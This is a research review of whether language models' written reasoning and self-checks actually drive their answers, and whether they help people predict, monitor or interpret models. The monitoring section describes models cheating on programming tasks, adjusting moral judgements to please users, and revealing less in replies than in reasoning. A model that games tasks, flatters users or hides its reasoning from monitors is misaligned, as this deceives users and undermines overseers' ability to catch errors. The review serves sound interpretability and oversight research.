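Lanham, Chen and colleagues used a test called early answering in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They had a chat model with 175 billion weights reason about multiple-choice questions, then cut its reasoning off after each sentence and asked for the answer at that point. If the model gives the same answer with most of the reasoning missing, the missing part probably did not produce the answer.

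In a second test, another model rewrote one sentence of the reasoning to contain a mistake, and the chat model continued from there. In one algebra problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the right answer is 7.2%. When the altered sentence said 20% instead of 24%, the chat model worked out 6% and picked 4.67% from the options, so it was clearly using the written reasoning.

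The first two columns of results below give roughly the average share of cuts, or of inserted mistakes, after which the model changed its answer:

| Questions | Reasoning cut | Mistake inserted | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (school and university subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
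| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

Reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time in algebra, but less than 10% of the time on ARC Easy and two other sets of school science questions. The model already got 96% of the ARC Easy questions right without reasoning, so there were few wrong answers to correct. Answers depended on the reasoning more on LogiQA than on any other set except AQuA, yet reasoning hardly improved accuracy on LogiQA.

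Early answering cannot isolate the effect of one self-check among several steps, because it removes all the reasoning after the cutoff. When the draft answer is already right, it also cannot distinguish a check that would have caught an error from one that would not, since the answer stays the same in both cases. The reasoning that Lanham and colleagues studied averaged only four sentences, while current reasoning models can write pages of reasoning with many checks.

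### Scoring a single step

*Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, October 2025) introduces the True-Thinking Score, a measure that deals with both problems. It estimates how much one step of the reasoning affects the answer. A 2026 revision of the paper covers newer models.

Write y for the answer the model gives after its complete reasoning. To find out how strongly the model favours y at some earlier point, the researchers stop it there, add the words "The final result is", and read the probability of y. They do this four times for each step, with the step either intact or altered, and with all the earlier steps either intact or altered:

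E₁ = P(y | earlier steps intact, step intact) − P(y | earlier steps intact, step altered)

E₂ = P(y | earlier steps altered, step intact) − P(y | earlier steps altered, step altered)

True-Thinking Score = ½ (|E₁| + |E₂|)

To alter a step, they shift its numbers by up to 3 in either direction. If the step being scored has no numbers, they delete it. They ignore the sign of each effect because a step that pushes the model away from y still influences the model.

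Suppose a model works out that 12 × 7 = 84, then writes the check "84 ÷ 7 = 12". The probabilities of the answer 84 might be as follows (these figures are invented):

| Earlier steps | Check intact | Check altered | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Altered | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

The score is ½ (0.01 + 0.45) = 0.23. With the earlier steps intact, the check makes almost no difference because the model already has the answer. If the earlier steps had been wrong, the check would often have led the model to the right answer. If the model ignored the check, both values in the first row might be 0.98 and both in the second 0.15, for a score of 0.

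Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less, meaning that altering it changes the probability of the answer by at most half a percentage point on average. On the MATH set of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B met this definition, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, a model with a trillion weights, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. High scores were rare; in a small DeepSeek model's reasoning on harder competition problems, only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3.

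Most of the decorative steps were calculations, but some were checks. In one, Nemotron3-Nano simplified a trigonometric expression to cot x, wrote "Check:" and repeated the algebra. Altering the numbers in that check changed the model's confidence in cot x by less than one part in a hundred billion, whether or not the earlier steps were intact. In another, a model had found that the side of an octagon was about 4.142 inches, which rounds to 4.14. It then wrote "Wait" and recalculated the side to more decimal places, which gave the same rounded answer. Every step of that recalculation scored below 0.005.

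A low score doesn't always mean the model ignored the step. If the model can work out the answer from the question alone, the probability of y may stay near 1 whatever the researchers alter, so no step can score highly. Scores can also be low when the altered steps mislead the model so badly that one intact step cannot restore the answer. Zhao and colleagues describe the score as an approximate probe that may miss some causal routes.

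Their pruning experiment makes the score more convincing. They ranked Nemotron3-Super-120B's reasoning steps by score, removed some of them and had the model answer from the rest. The model kept most of its accuracy without the lower-scoring half of the steps, but accuracy fell quickly when they removed the highest-scoring steps first. They also trained Nemotron3-Nano on 300 examples of its own reasoning, pruned this way. On MATH, its average reasoning shrank from 732 to 488 tokens, and its accuracy stayed at 88%.

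### Getting a model to use a check it ignored

A correct check that the model ignores is more worrying than a redundant one, because the model has written down what it needs and still gets the answer wrong. Zhao and colleagues produced such cases by altering the numbers in a model's earlier steps and leaving a correct check in place. They selected cases where every step of the check scored below 0.005 and the model followed the altered steps to a wrong answer.

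They then steered the model with a direction computed by subtracting the average activations at steps that scored zero from the average at steps that scored at least 0.9. Adding this direction to the tokens of the ignored check, at the layer where it worked best, led the model to the right answer in about 51% of the cases. Without steering, the model got none of these cases right, because they had chosen only cases where it failed.

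The steering supplied no arithmetic, so the correct answers probably came from the check itself. The steering also seems to have worked partly through attention, since steered steps received on average about three times as much attention from the rest of the text as before. Like the steering of Gemma's entity features, this shows that researchers can control whether a model uses a check, but not that this direction normally determines whether it does.

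The effect also differed between models. In a related test, the researchers steered models towards steps containing mistakes that the models had so far ignored. On MATH, this made the distilled Qwen model give a wrong answer in 49.8% of cases, compared with 2.0% when they steered it in a random direction. For the distilled Llama model, the figures were 14.0% and 5.0%.

### When the answer appears inside the network

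Instead of altering the text, researchers can compare it with the model's activations. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, did this for nine open models with 7 to 32 billion weights, on seven sets of questions. They used the logit lens, a method that treats the activations in a middle layer as if they were the last layer's and converts them into probabilities for the next token. They counted the model as committed once the right answer's probability exceeded 0.3, and they counted the text as having reached the answer once the right answer appeared in it. Their measure is

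timing agreement = steps at which both or neither hold / all steps

The average was 61.9%, but results depended far more on the questions than on the model. Llama 3.1 8B reached 91.4% on simple logic puzzles, while Qwen2.5-32B reached 4.4% on ProsQA, which involves tracing links through a graph. In one ProsQA problem, a distilled DeepSeek model gave the right answer a probability above 0.8 from the first step, then wrote more than 30 further steps, including an offer to verify the path.

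The ProsQA result is hard to interpret because models solved almost none of these problems without reasoning and more than 94% with it. A model that had finished after one step should not have needed the rest. The logit lens may sometimes detect a leading candidate that is not yet the model's final answer. The measure also tracks only the correct answer, so it misses cases where a model has already reached a wrong one.

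The most common mismatch, 58.0% of those detected, was a step at which the text and the activations disagreed and the answer's probability hardly changed. Li and colleagues call these "confabulated steps". They examined 314 responses containing 1,704 such steps and found that the model's answer did not change during any of them. They argue that real verification would have led to at least a few revisions.

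This result follows partly from the definition of a confabulated step. A step counted as confabulated only if it changed the answer's probability by less than 0.02, which would normally exclude any check that caused a revision. Checks that successfully confirmed the answer would still be included, because they also leave its probability nearly unchanged.

A text-replacement test gives stronger evidence, because it measures something that the selection did not fix in advance. In 1,733 responses, the researchers replaced one confabulated step with text of the same length from another problem, left the rest of the reasoning in place and had the model answer:

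| Step replaced | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Confabulated step | −0.2 points |
| A step one or two places away | −2.0 points |
| A random step that was not confabulated | −2.1 points |

The first figure could easily be due to chance, but its difference from the other two probably isn't, so the models were getting little from the confabulated steps. But replacing an ordinary step with irrelevant text lowered accuracy by only about two points, so most single steps are dispensable. PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles, was an exception. Replacing a confabulated step there lowered accuracy by 8.8 points, so some of the steps labeled confabulated helped the models on those puzzles.

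Cutting the reasoning at these steps also gave mixed results. On logical deduction and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), models scored 8.0 and 4.5 points higher when the cut came at a confabulated step rather than a nearby one. Where the cut came made no difference on MATH or graduate-level science questions. Li and colleagues suggest that on these harder sets the model is still computing at the confabulated step, so a cut there removes useful work.

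### Recall questions and harder questions

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They tracked each response in three ways. A probe predicted the model's final answer from the activations so far, and a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and judged whether it pointed to an option. They also used early answering, which they call forced answering.

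On MMLU, the probe and forced answering predicted the final answer well from the beginning, long before the monitor could. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three started near chance and improved gradually. To put a number on this, the researchers compared how fast the accuracy of each method rose over the course of the reasoning. A gap near zero means that the text revealed the answer about as fast as the model arrived at it:

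| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Boppana and colleagues attribute the difference to recall, since most MMLU questions need a remembered fact while most GPQA-Diamond questions need several steps. The difference is large for DeepSeek-R1 and smaller for GPT-OSS.

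One MMLU question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe was more than 90% confident in option B before DeepSeek-R1 had written a word. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence did not change. Another question asked what a line of code would print in Python 3. The probe's confidence in option B, which fits the older Python 2, rose to 90% as the model worked through the options. At step 38 the model identified the difference between the versions, and the text and the probe's prediction changed together.

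The Python example shows why we shouldn't read too much into an early prediction. If a probe can predict the final answer from the start, the model's first leaning survived, but what the model wrote later may still have been able to overturn it. If DeepSeek-R1 had overlooked the version number, its reasoning on that question would have looked as theatrical as its reasoning about the New World Order.

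The researchers also tested whether visible changes of mind reflect real uncertainty. The monitor marked every step at which the model backtracked, reconsidered or announced a realisation. These steps made up 2.0% of all steps in the 215 of 522 MMLU responses where the probe was at least 90% confident from start to finish, and 4.5% in the others. Backtracking and reconsideration are therefore a sign of real uncertainty in the response as a whole. Boppana and colleagues write in their summary that they occur "almost exclusively" where the probe finds large shifts in belief, but that claim is stronger than a roughly doubled rate supports.

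The link is also weaker at the level of single steps. In DeepSeek-R1's MMLU responses, reconsideration was twice as likely in the ten steps after a shift in the probe's prediction as at other times, but this pattern did not appear on GPQA-Diamond. In GPT-OSS, written reconsideration tended to come before the shift. The results also changed considerably with the length of the window and how large a shift had to be to count. A reader who sees "wait, that's wrong" can reasonably infer that the model was unsure at some stage, but not that its answer changed at that sentence.

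### How often rechecking fixes an error

Several studies have counted how often written checks correct an answer. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined what eight reasoning models wrote after first reaching a candidate answer to mathematics problems. This later text made up 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. In most settings, fewer than 2% of the reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1's checks after its first answer corrected only five failed answers, all by fixing the format.

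Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, also counted checks made during the reasoning. They had GPT-5 label the steps that four open models wrote while solving competition mathematics. Often around a third of the steps were reflective, with the model commenting on its own reasoning. In Qwen3-8B's responses, 40–58% of these reflective steps rechecked an earlier result, and the rest were mostly changes of strategy. Between 85% and 95% of the rechecks confirmed the earlier result and altered nothing. The share that changes nothing may depend on the problems, because about 30% of the roughly 10,000 rechecks that Long and colleagues collected on older competition problems were needed to correct something.

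They then tested what happens without the rechecks. A small classifier watched for sentences that began one, and software inserted a line stating that the result needed no further checking. In the selective version, the software first looked up the 30 most similar rechecks from the collection and intervened only if more than 80% of them had been unnecessary. These are average accuracies over five sets of problems:

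| Model | No intervention | All rechecks suppressed | Selected rechecks suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.0% | 79.6% | 81.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 66.7% | 64.2% | 65.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 82.9% | 81.2% | 83.5% |

Suppressing every recheck lowered scores by 1.4 to 2.5 points, so the rechecks as a group helped. That loss could be an underestimate, because models sometimes began checking again after the inserted line, or an overestimate, because the line presented the result as fine even when it was wrong. Selective suppression produced gains of about half a point, which are small enough to be chance but suggest that many rechecks can be removed without harm.

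In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) searched more than a million responses for points where a model switched approaches, a bigger step than rechecking a result. The switch usually came with a word such as "wait". The responses came from small Qwen and Llama models during training on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles. Only 6.31% contained such a shift. For the smallest Qwen model, responses with a shift were right 2.57% of the time, compared with 16.44% for those without.

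That comparison exaggerates the harm, because shifts were most common on the sliding-block puzzles, which the model almost never solved. In mathematics alone, the figures were 14.4% and 32.7%. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared responses to the same problem, the gap shrank to about 8 points. Even this gap doesn't prove that shifts cause harm, since a model may shift because its attempt is already going badly. In crosswords, responses with a shift were right more often than those without one, but the difference was within the margin of error when comparing responses to the same clue.

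Reconsideration worked better when the researchers triggered it. They had the model answer, then ran it again with an added line telling it to reconsider. In mathematics, accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. Out of 320,000 answers, the second pass corrected 50,574 wrong ones (about 23% of the wrong answers) and spoiled 23,500 right ones (also about 23%). When these rates are equal, accuracy rises only if the model starts with more wrong answers than right ones, as this one did. Because the comparison was with the first attempt, part of the gain may have come from having a second try.

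Li and colleagues also got mixed results when they added a request to verify each step. Qwen 3.5 9B's accuracy rose from 27.5% to 77.5% on 40 logical deduction problems, but Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 87.5% to 65.0% on PrOntoQA. Llama also rose from 0% to 40% on GPQA-Diamond, where guessing among the four options would score about 25%. The initial zero probably means that the first pass often failed to produce a usable answer, which a second pass could fix without checking anything.

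### Why most checks change nothing

Checks hardly ever change an answer, and many steps have no measurable effect, yet removing all the rechecks lowers accuracy. These findings can all be true partly because most first answers are right. Suppose a model solves 100 problems and its first answer is right on 85. It checks every answer, fixes three of the 15 wrong ones and leaves the rest unchanged. Then 97 of its 100 checks confirmed the first answer, correctly in 85 cases and wrongly in 12. Accuracy has still risen by three percentage points, which is consistent with the gains in *First Try Matters*, and the number of errors has fallen by a fifth.

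The share of checks that confirm the draft is therefore a poor measure of whether checks work. A better measure is the share of wrong drafts that the checks catch, which is 20% in this example. Such checks would be weak but would still have some effect. The 85–95% that Long and colleagues report and the 2% in *First Try Matters* don't measure this, because both count all checks, not just those on wrong results.

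Redundancy explains more of it. A long chain of thought often states the same result several times, so a model can lose any one statement without losing the result. This is why replacing an ordinary step lowered the scores of Li and colleagues' models by only two points. The True-Thinking Score allows for some of this redundancy by altering the earlier steps, and by that measure 30–60% of steps still have almost no effect in the models mentioned above. Overall, the evidence indicates that many written checks have little or no effect on the answer, a minority change it, and both kinds can appear in the same response and look alike.

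How much a model needs its reasoning also seems to matter. Answers depended least on the written reasoning when the model could answer without it, as with easy science questions and MMLU. The effect of model size is less clear. Lanham and colleagues found that larger models relied less on their reasoning on most tasks, and Boppana and colleagues could read the final answer earlier in the largest DeepSeek model than in the small ones. But Zhao and colleagues found that larger models generally had fewer decorative steps. The first two results partly reflect what larger models already know, whereas competition mathematics still requires them to work through the problem.

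### What this implies for single facts

Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics, logic and multiple-choice questions. The results may apply only partly to remembered facts, because a model cannot work those out again the way it can redo a calculation.

When a model knows a fact well, a written check probably doesn't change its answer most of the time. The MMLU results, including the New World Order example, suggest this. For example, a model that names Sidney Lumet as the director of "12 Angry Men" and then writes out a check of his career would probably have given the same name without the check.

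MMLU may be a poor guide for obscure facts, because its questions include the right answer among the options. When a question has no options, the answer may not be readable at the start because the model has not yet recalled it. A written check might then change the answer, but perhaps only by adding computing time, as meaningless filler did for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Written checks would not necessarily be better if they had more influence on the answer, because a false statement in a check could then make the answer wrong.

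The closest to a direct test is an extra experiment by Zhao and colleagues on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Shifting numbers would not work there, so they had GPT-5 rewrite the steps. For a question about where to find magazines among other printed works, GPT-5 changed a statement about bookstores into one about train stations. As in mathematics, most steps scored near zero and a few scored high. The steering direction they had found in competition mathematics also affected whether models used these steps.

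The same design would suit open factual questions. An experimenter could change the draft from "Sidney Lumet" to "William Friedkin", keep the check, including its statement that Lumet made his debut with "12 Angry Men", and see whether the model returns to Lumet. Repeating the test with a different film in the check would show how much that statement contributed. For a film this famous, the model might return to Lumet whatever the check contained, so the test would be most informative on facts the model recalls only some of the time. None of these experiments ran such a test, so how often a written check decides the answer to an open factual question remains unmeasured.

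## Does self-checking make models easier to interpret?

A written self-check gives a reader more to go on than an answer alone. Whether it makes the model easier to interpret depends on what the reader wants to do, since researchers use "interpretable" for at least three different abilities:

- Prediction: a reader can tell how the model will respond to a related question.
- Monitoring: a person or a second model can notice when something is wrong with an output.
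- Mechanism: an analyst can trace the computation that produced the answer.

A check can help with one of these but not the others. For example, a monitor can use the probability that a model assigns to "True" to flag a doubtful answer, but that probability doesn't include reasons that would help someone predict the model's other answers.

Each ability also needs its own evidence. To show a gain in prediction, people who see the check must predict more of the model's other answers correctly than people who don't. A gain in monitoring means a larger value of

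gap = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

If self-checks lead readers to accept more correct and incorrect answers alike, readers trust the model more but don't judge it any better. A check accurately describes how the model produced its answer only if changing the part of the computation it describes changes the answer in the way the check implies.

### The argument for a gain

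The case that self-checking helps has four premises:

1. The model writes its check down.
2. The text reflects the computation that decided the answer.
3. Readers understand the text.
4. Readers who understand it judge the model better.

Many checks, such as confidence scores and signals in the activations, produce no text. When a check does produce text, users may not see it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summary of the reasoning instead of the reasoning itself. Developers can avoid this by choosing a method such as VeriFY, whose traces are short enough to display, and their own monitors can read the full text in any case.

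A more serious objection to the claim that the text reflects the computation is that many written checks have little effect on the answer. One reply is that an account can be useful without being complete. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing that 2 × 2 = 4. A monitor can still follow the text by supplying that fact itself. This reply holds only for steps the reader can fill in, which excludes influences the reader has no reason to suspect, such as a model's tendency to approve an answer because it produced that answer.

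Readers can also understand a sentence without knowing what it did. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of a reasoning step as

importance = P(same final answer | text up to and including the step) − P(same final answer | text before the step)

They estimated these probabilities by having the model continue from each point many times. In one geometry problem, the model wrote two similar sentences about checking its work, one about a possible error in the problem setup and the other about a possible error in the coordinates of a point. The first left the probability of the final answer unchanged, but the second raised it from about 52% to about 94% because it led the model to a wrong sign.

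Du and colleagues then asked other models to identify the important steps from the text. In the reasoning of a small Qwen model, only 1.8% of steps changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points. The best judge without special training scored about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Training helped mainly with responses that ended in a wrong answer. Among the 0.5% of steps that the trained judges ranked highest, 55–60% were important in wrong responses, compared with only 8–16% in right ones. Wrong responses may have been easier to judge because the important step was often the one that stated the final answer.

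A useful step can still score low on importance if the model would have written an equivalent step anyway. The experiment also covered only small models and mathematics, and the judges were models, so people might do better or worse. But the results give a reason to doubt that anyone can tell which checks work just by reading them.

Du and colleagues also gave a small reasoning model 100 questions about who was in the wrong in a personal conflict. Without a hint, 58% of its responses contained at least one important step, compared with 15% when the prompt suggested an answer. When a model can see its draft while checking it, the draft might act like such a hint and settle the answer before the check begins, though the researchers did not test this.

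### Predicting the model's other answers

The best evidence that a model's own words help with prediction is a test by Mayne and colleagues, in which explanations produced 11–37% of the possible improvement. The test used 7,000 pairs of cases that differed in at most two details, mostly drawn from existing datasets on subjects such as heart disease and bank marketing. Across subjects, the benefit ranged from 6.0% for moral dilemmas to 42.8% for diabetes diagnoses.

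No explanation could have reached 100%, because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated that perfect knowledge of Qwen3-32B's usual answers would have achieved 77.8% of the improvement, compared with 35.6% for its explanations. Most of the shortfall therefore came from the explanations rather than from randomness in the answers.

They also replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer:

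| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |

A model's own explanations were consistently better than another model's, but the other model's explanations still provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit. Most of the gain must therefore come from information any capable model could provide, such as which symptoms matter for a diagnosis. A self-check could likewise help readers by supplying relevant facts, while revealing little about the model that wrote it.

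The predictors in that study were models, but Hong and Roth (2026) ran a similar test with 28 people in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* Participants saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and predicted how GPT-4 would answer an altered question. They then saw GPT-4's explanation and predicted again. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

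The two-point gain is about 5% of the possible improvement by Mayne and colleagues' measure, and with 700 predictions in each round, it could be chance. People's confidence rose much more, although some of that rise may come from seeing the same question twice. Model judges gained far more from the explanations, about 15 points for the stronger judge and 30 for the weaker one, so tests with models may overstate how much people learn.

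Explanations helped most when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question. Persuasive details sometimes misled people. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

Many factual self-checks state facts without stating a rule. A check that recalls Lumet's first feature, for example, does little to help a reader predict how the model would answer a question about another director. A VeriFY trace, however, implies a rule, which is to abstain when two answers disagree. A reader who sees the conflicting answers "Eisenhower" and "Truman" in a trace could predict that the model will abstain, and perhaps that it will be unreliable on other questions about the same period.

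### Monitoring written reasoning

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of a model's behaviour. Its 13 evaluations fall into three types. Some change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and test whether the monitor can tell why the behaviour changed. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions and test whether the monitor can tell which one the model used. The rest test whether the monitor can detect a property of the output, such as cheating on a programming task.

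In its simplest form, the score is

score = share of real cases flagged × share of other cases left unflagged

A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that gets 80% of the real cases and 90% of the others right scores 0.72.

In almost every setting, monitors given a model's reasoning did much better than monitors given only its actions and final outputs. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. But monitoring worked very poorly on a test of whether models adjust their moral judgements to please the user.

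The researchers also asked the model follow-up questions, such as whether it had used a hint. This helped monitors, but less so when they could read only the model's reply and not its reasoning. OpenAI concludes that models disclose less in their answers to users than in their reasoning. A self-check written for the user might therefore reveal less than one in the chain of thought, even if both concern the same draft.

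These scores are sensitive to noise. In the tests that add a hint, researchers estimate its effect on a question as the rate of the behaviour with the hint minus the rate without it, using 30 attempts for each. If the hint has no real effect, the estimate will still be above zero about half the time, and the monitor is then marked as missing an influence that didn't exist. Guan and colleagues found that this explained an apparent fall in monitorability late in one training run. They now use some of the attempts to select questions and the rest to calculate the score. OpenAI has added the results to its published model reports.

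Developers may also be able to make reasoning more useful to monitors. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) describes rewarding models for reasoning that carried more information about the final output. Monitors could then judge the models better, and the improvements coincided with more faithful reasoning.

This is good evidence that readable reasoning helps monitors catch misbehaviour, since a model that cheats may write down its plan. Factual errors are different because there is no plan to find. If a model has learned the myth that people use a tenth of their brains, its self-check will contain the same mistake, and a monitor that has the correct information could catch the error from the answer alone. A self-check helps more when it adds claims that the monitor can test separately. If a model defends "William Friedkin" as the director of the 1957 film by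 dating his first feature to that year, a monitor that has the correct date gets a second chance to spot the problem.

### Asking a model about itself

If a model's reports about itself were accurate, an analyst could also learn the mechanism by asking the model. Binder and colleagues proposed a way to test this in 2024. As Mayne and colleagues describe it, a model with privileged knowledge of itself should be more informative about its own behaviour than a second model that has seen only the first model's inputs and outputs. The self-explanations in the table above pass that test by a small margin. This result does not show how the model gets the information or whether it could describe the computation behind a particular answer.

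*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments by Lindsey at Anthropic, first published in October 2025, that tested self-reports more directly. The researchers told the model that they might inject the activation pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters. They then did so while the model was running and asked whether it noticed anything. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes reported the injection straight away and named the concept.

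According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 correctly reported concepts injected into their activations about 20% of the time, with almost no false alarms. Because the researchers chose what to inject, they could compare each report with a known cause, which is rarely possible for ordinary reasoning. But even a correct report may contain invented details. For example, the wording of the prompt may have led Claude to describe an injected concept as unnaturally intense.

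Other researchers have since reproduced the effect in open models. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that the models' output probabilities reflected an injection even though the models usually denied one when asked. Training can make the reports much more reliable. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites work by Rivera and Africa in which a lightly retrained model detected up to 95.5% of injections and named 71.2% of concepts it had not seen in training.

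Researchers still dispute what the models detect. *Latent Introspection* cites a study in which models could not reliably distinguish a change to their activations from a matching change to the input text. They may therefore detect that something is unusual without identifying its source as internal. Che and Li's doubt about steering also applies to artificial injections, since a model might report an added signal but not the signals it ordinarily uses.

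OpenAI has also trained models to confess their errors, and it describes its follow-up questions as similar in spirit. Mayne and colleagues cite this work as one of several signs that training can make models report internal information more accurately. Such reports would complement a factual self-check because they concern what the model did, not whether its answer is true. A model might report that it had guessed Adam Kalai's birthday, but it could not confess to a false belief that it has no reason to doubt.

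A written check can help an analyst even if the model cannot describe its own workings. It puts a draft, a second answer and a verdict in known places in the text, where the analyst can change any of them without special tools. If changing the verdict from "consistent" to "inconsistent" makes the model abstain, the verdict is one cause of the model's behaviour. The analyst would still have to look inside the network to find the signals that led the model to write "consistent".

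### How people respond to checks and confidence scores

Palod and colleagues tested whether explanations help people judge answers they can't easily verify. They recruited high school graduates and gave each of them eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers by DeepSeek-R1. Half of the answers were wrong. Each of the five groups had 25 people and saw a different kind of explanation:

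| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't fully support their conclusion that reasoning persuades people to accept answers whether or not they are right, and that only arguments on both sides improve people's judgement. People who saw the full reasoning accepted more right answers but no more wrong ones, and the gap between their two acceptance rates was as large as in the group who saw arguments on both sides. The group who saw both sides accepted wrong answers least often, but each percentage rests on about 100 judgements, so a difference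 of seven points could easily be due to chance.

People were poor judges of which explanations had helped them. They judged 55.8% of the answers correctly when they found the full reasoning helpful, and 66.7% when they found it unhelpful. They accepted 86.7% of the answers in the first case and 35.6% in the second. They most often gave a good rating to the one-sided argument, which a different model had written after the answer was settled.

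Confidence labels also change people's opinions of an answer. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults a chatbot's answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or a blood pressure drug. Among participants who saw a confidence label, answers marked high confidence scored 3.77 out of 5 for perceived accuracy, and those marked low confidence scored 3.62. The effect was about the same for right and wrong answers. The researchers had assigned the labels without regard to correctness, so the labels could not have helped people judge the answers. The experiment shows that people give some weight to a label whether or not it deserves it. A label can therefore improve their judgement only if it separates right answers from wrong ones.

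In interviews with eight users, Warren and colleagues found that some took confidence as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already "double-checked", so she didn't need to. Labeling an answer as self-checked would encourage the same conclusion, even though the model may have used the same faulty memory for the check as for the draft.

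In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people answered medical questions with a chatbot's help. One display broke the chatbot's answer into supporting and opposing arguments, each with its own level of uncertainty, and people who saw it did fewer web searches and opened fewer links. Another highlighted uncertain words, which made people agree with the chatbot more often. None of the displays reliably made people's answers more accurate. The display with separate arguments is the most like a written self-check, which suggests that showing a self-check could discourage people from doing their own checking.

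People's preferences are a weaker guide to interpretability than how well they judge answers. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), 50 participants chose the most helpful of several ways to present reasoning. None chose self-consistency, while 13 chose a format in which the model makes a plan and then follows it. Agreement between attempts can still be a good signal for software, even if people don't like to read it.

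### A system with "explainable verification traces"

In *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Joseph (2026) explicitly claims that the CoVe-RAG+ system improves explainability. The system combines Chain-of-Verification with a search for engineering documents. It answers each verification question from the documents, searches again if its confidence is low, and gives the user a report with a justification and sources for each claim.

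Five mechanical engineers rated a sample of 100 answers. For explainability, defined as how clear and logical the explanations were, the new system averaged 4.5 out of 5 and ordinary Chain-of-Verification averaged 3.0. These ratings measure what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility. The paper assumes that clearer reports make the system easier to understand, but nobody tested whether the reports helped the engineers predict its behaviour or catch its errors. Engineers can look up the sources, which could help them verify an answer but doesn't show how the model reached it.

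The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the traces, because the new system had documents and the ordinary version did not. Joseph reports factual accuracy scores of 55.9 for ordinary Chain-of-Verification, 60.8 for document search alone and 71.4 for the combined system. Dhuliawala and colleagues reported exactly these three figures in 2023 for biographies written with no check, with the joint check and with the factor-and-revise check. The match makes it hard to treat Joseph's scores as independent measurements.

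### An experiment that would test the claim

None of these studies tested whether training a model to check its own facts changes how well people understand it. The closest ones varied the explanation people saw, and in most of them the explanation was not a factual self-check.

A direct test would use two copies of one model, one trained to write VeriFY traces and the other trained to answer or abstain on the same questions without a trace. Researchers would select questions on which both copies gave the same response. Otherwise, the more accurate copy might seem easier to interpret only because people who trust it are right more often.

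Participants would see one of four things:

- the response of the copy trained without traces
- the response of the copy trained with traces, but with the trace hidden
- the same response with its trace
- the same response with a trace written by a different model

The first two displays would look identical, so any difference in how well people predict the two copies would come from the training. Comparing the second display with the third would measure the effect of showing the trace. The trace from a different model would help measure how much of that effect comes from relevant facts that any model could supply, as in the comparison by Mayne and colleagues.

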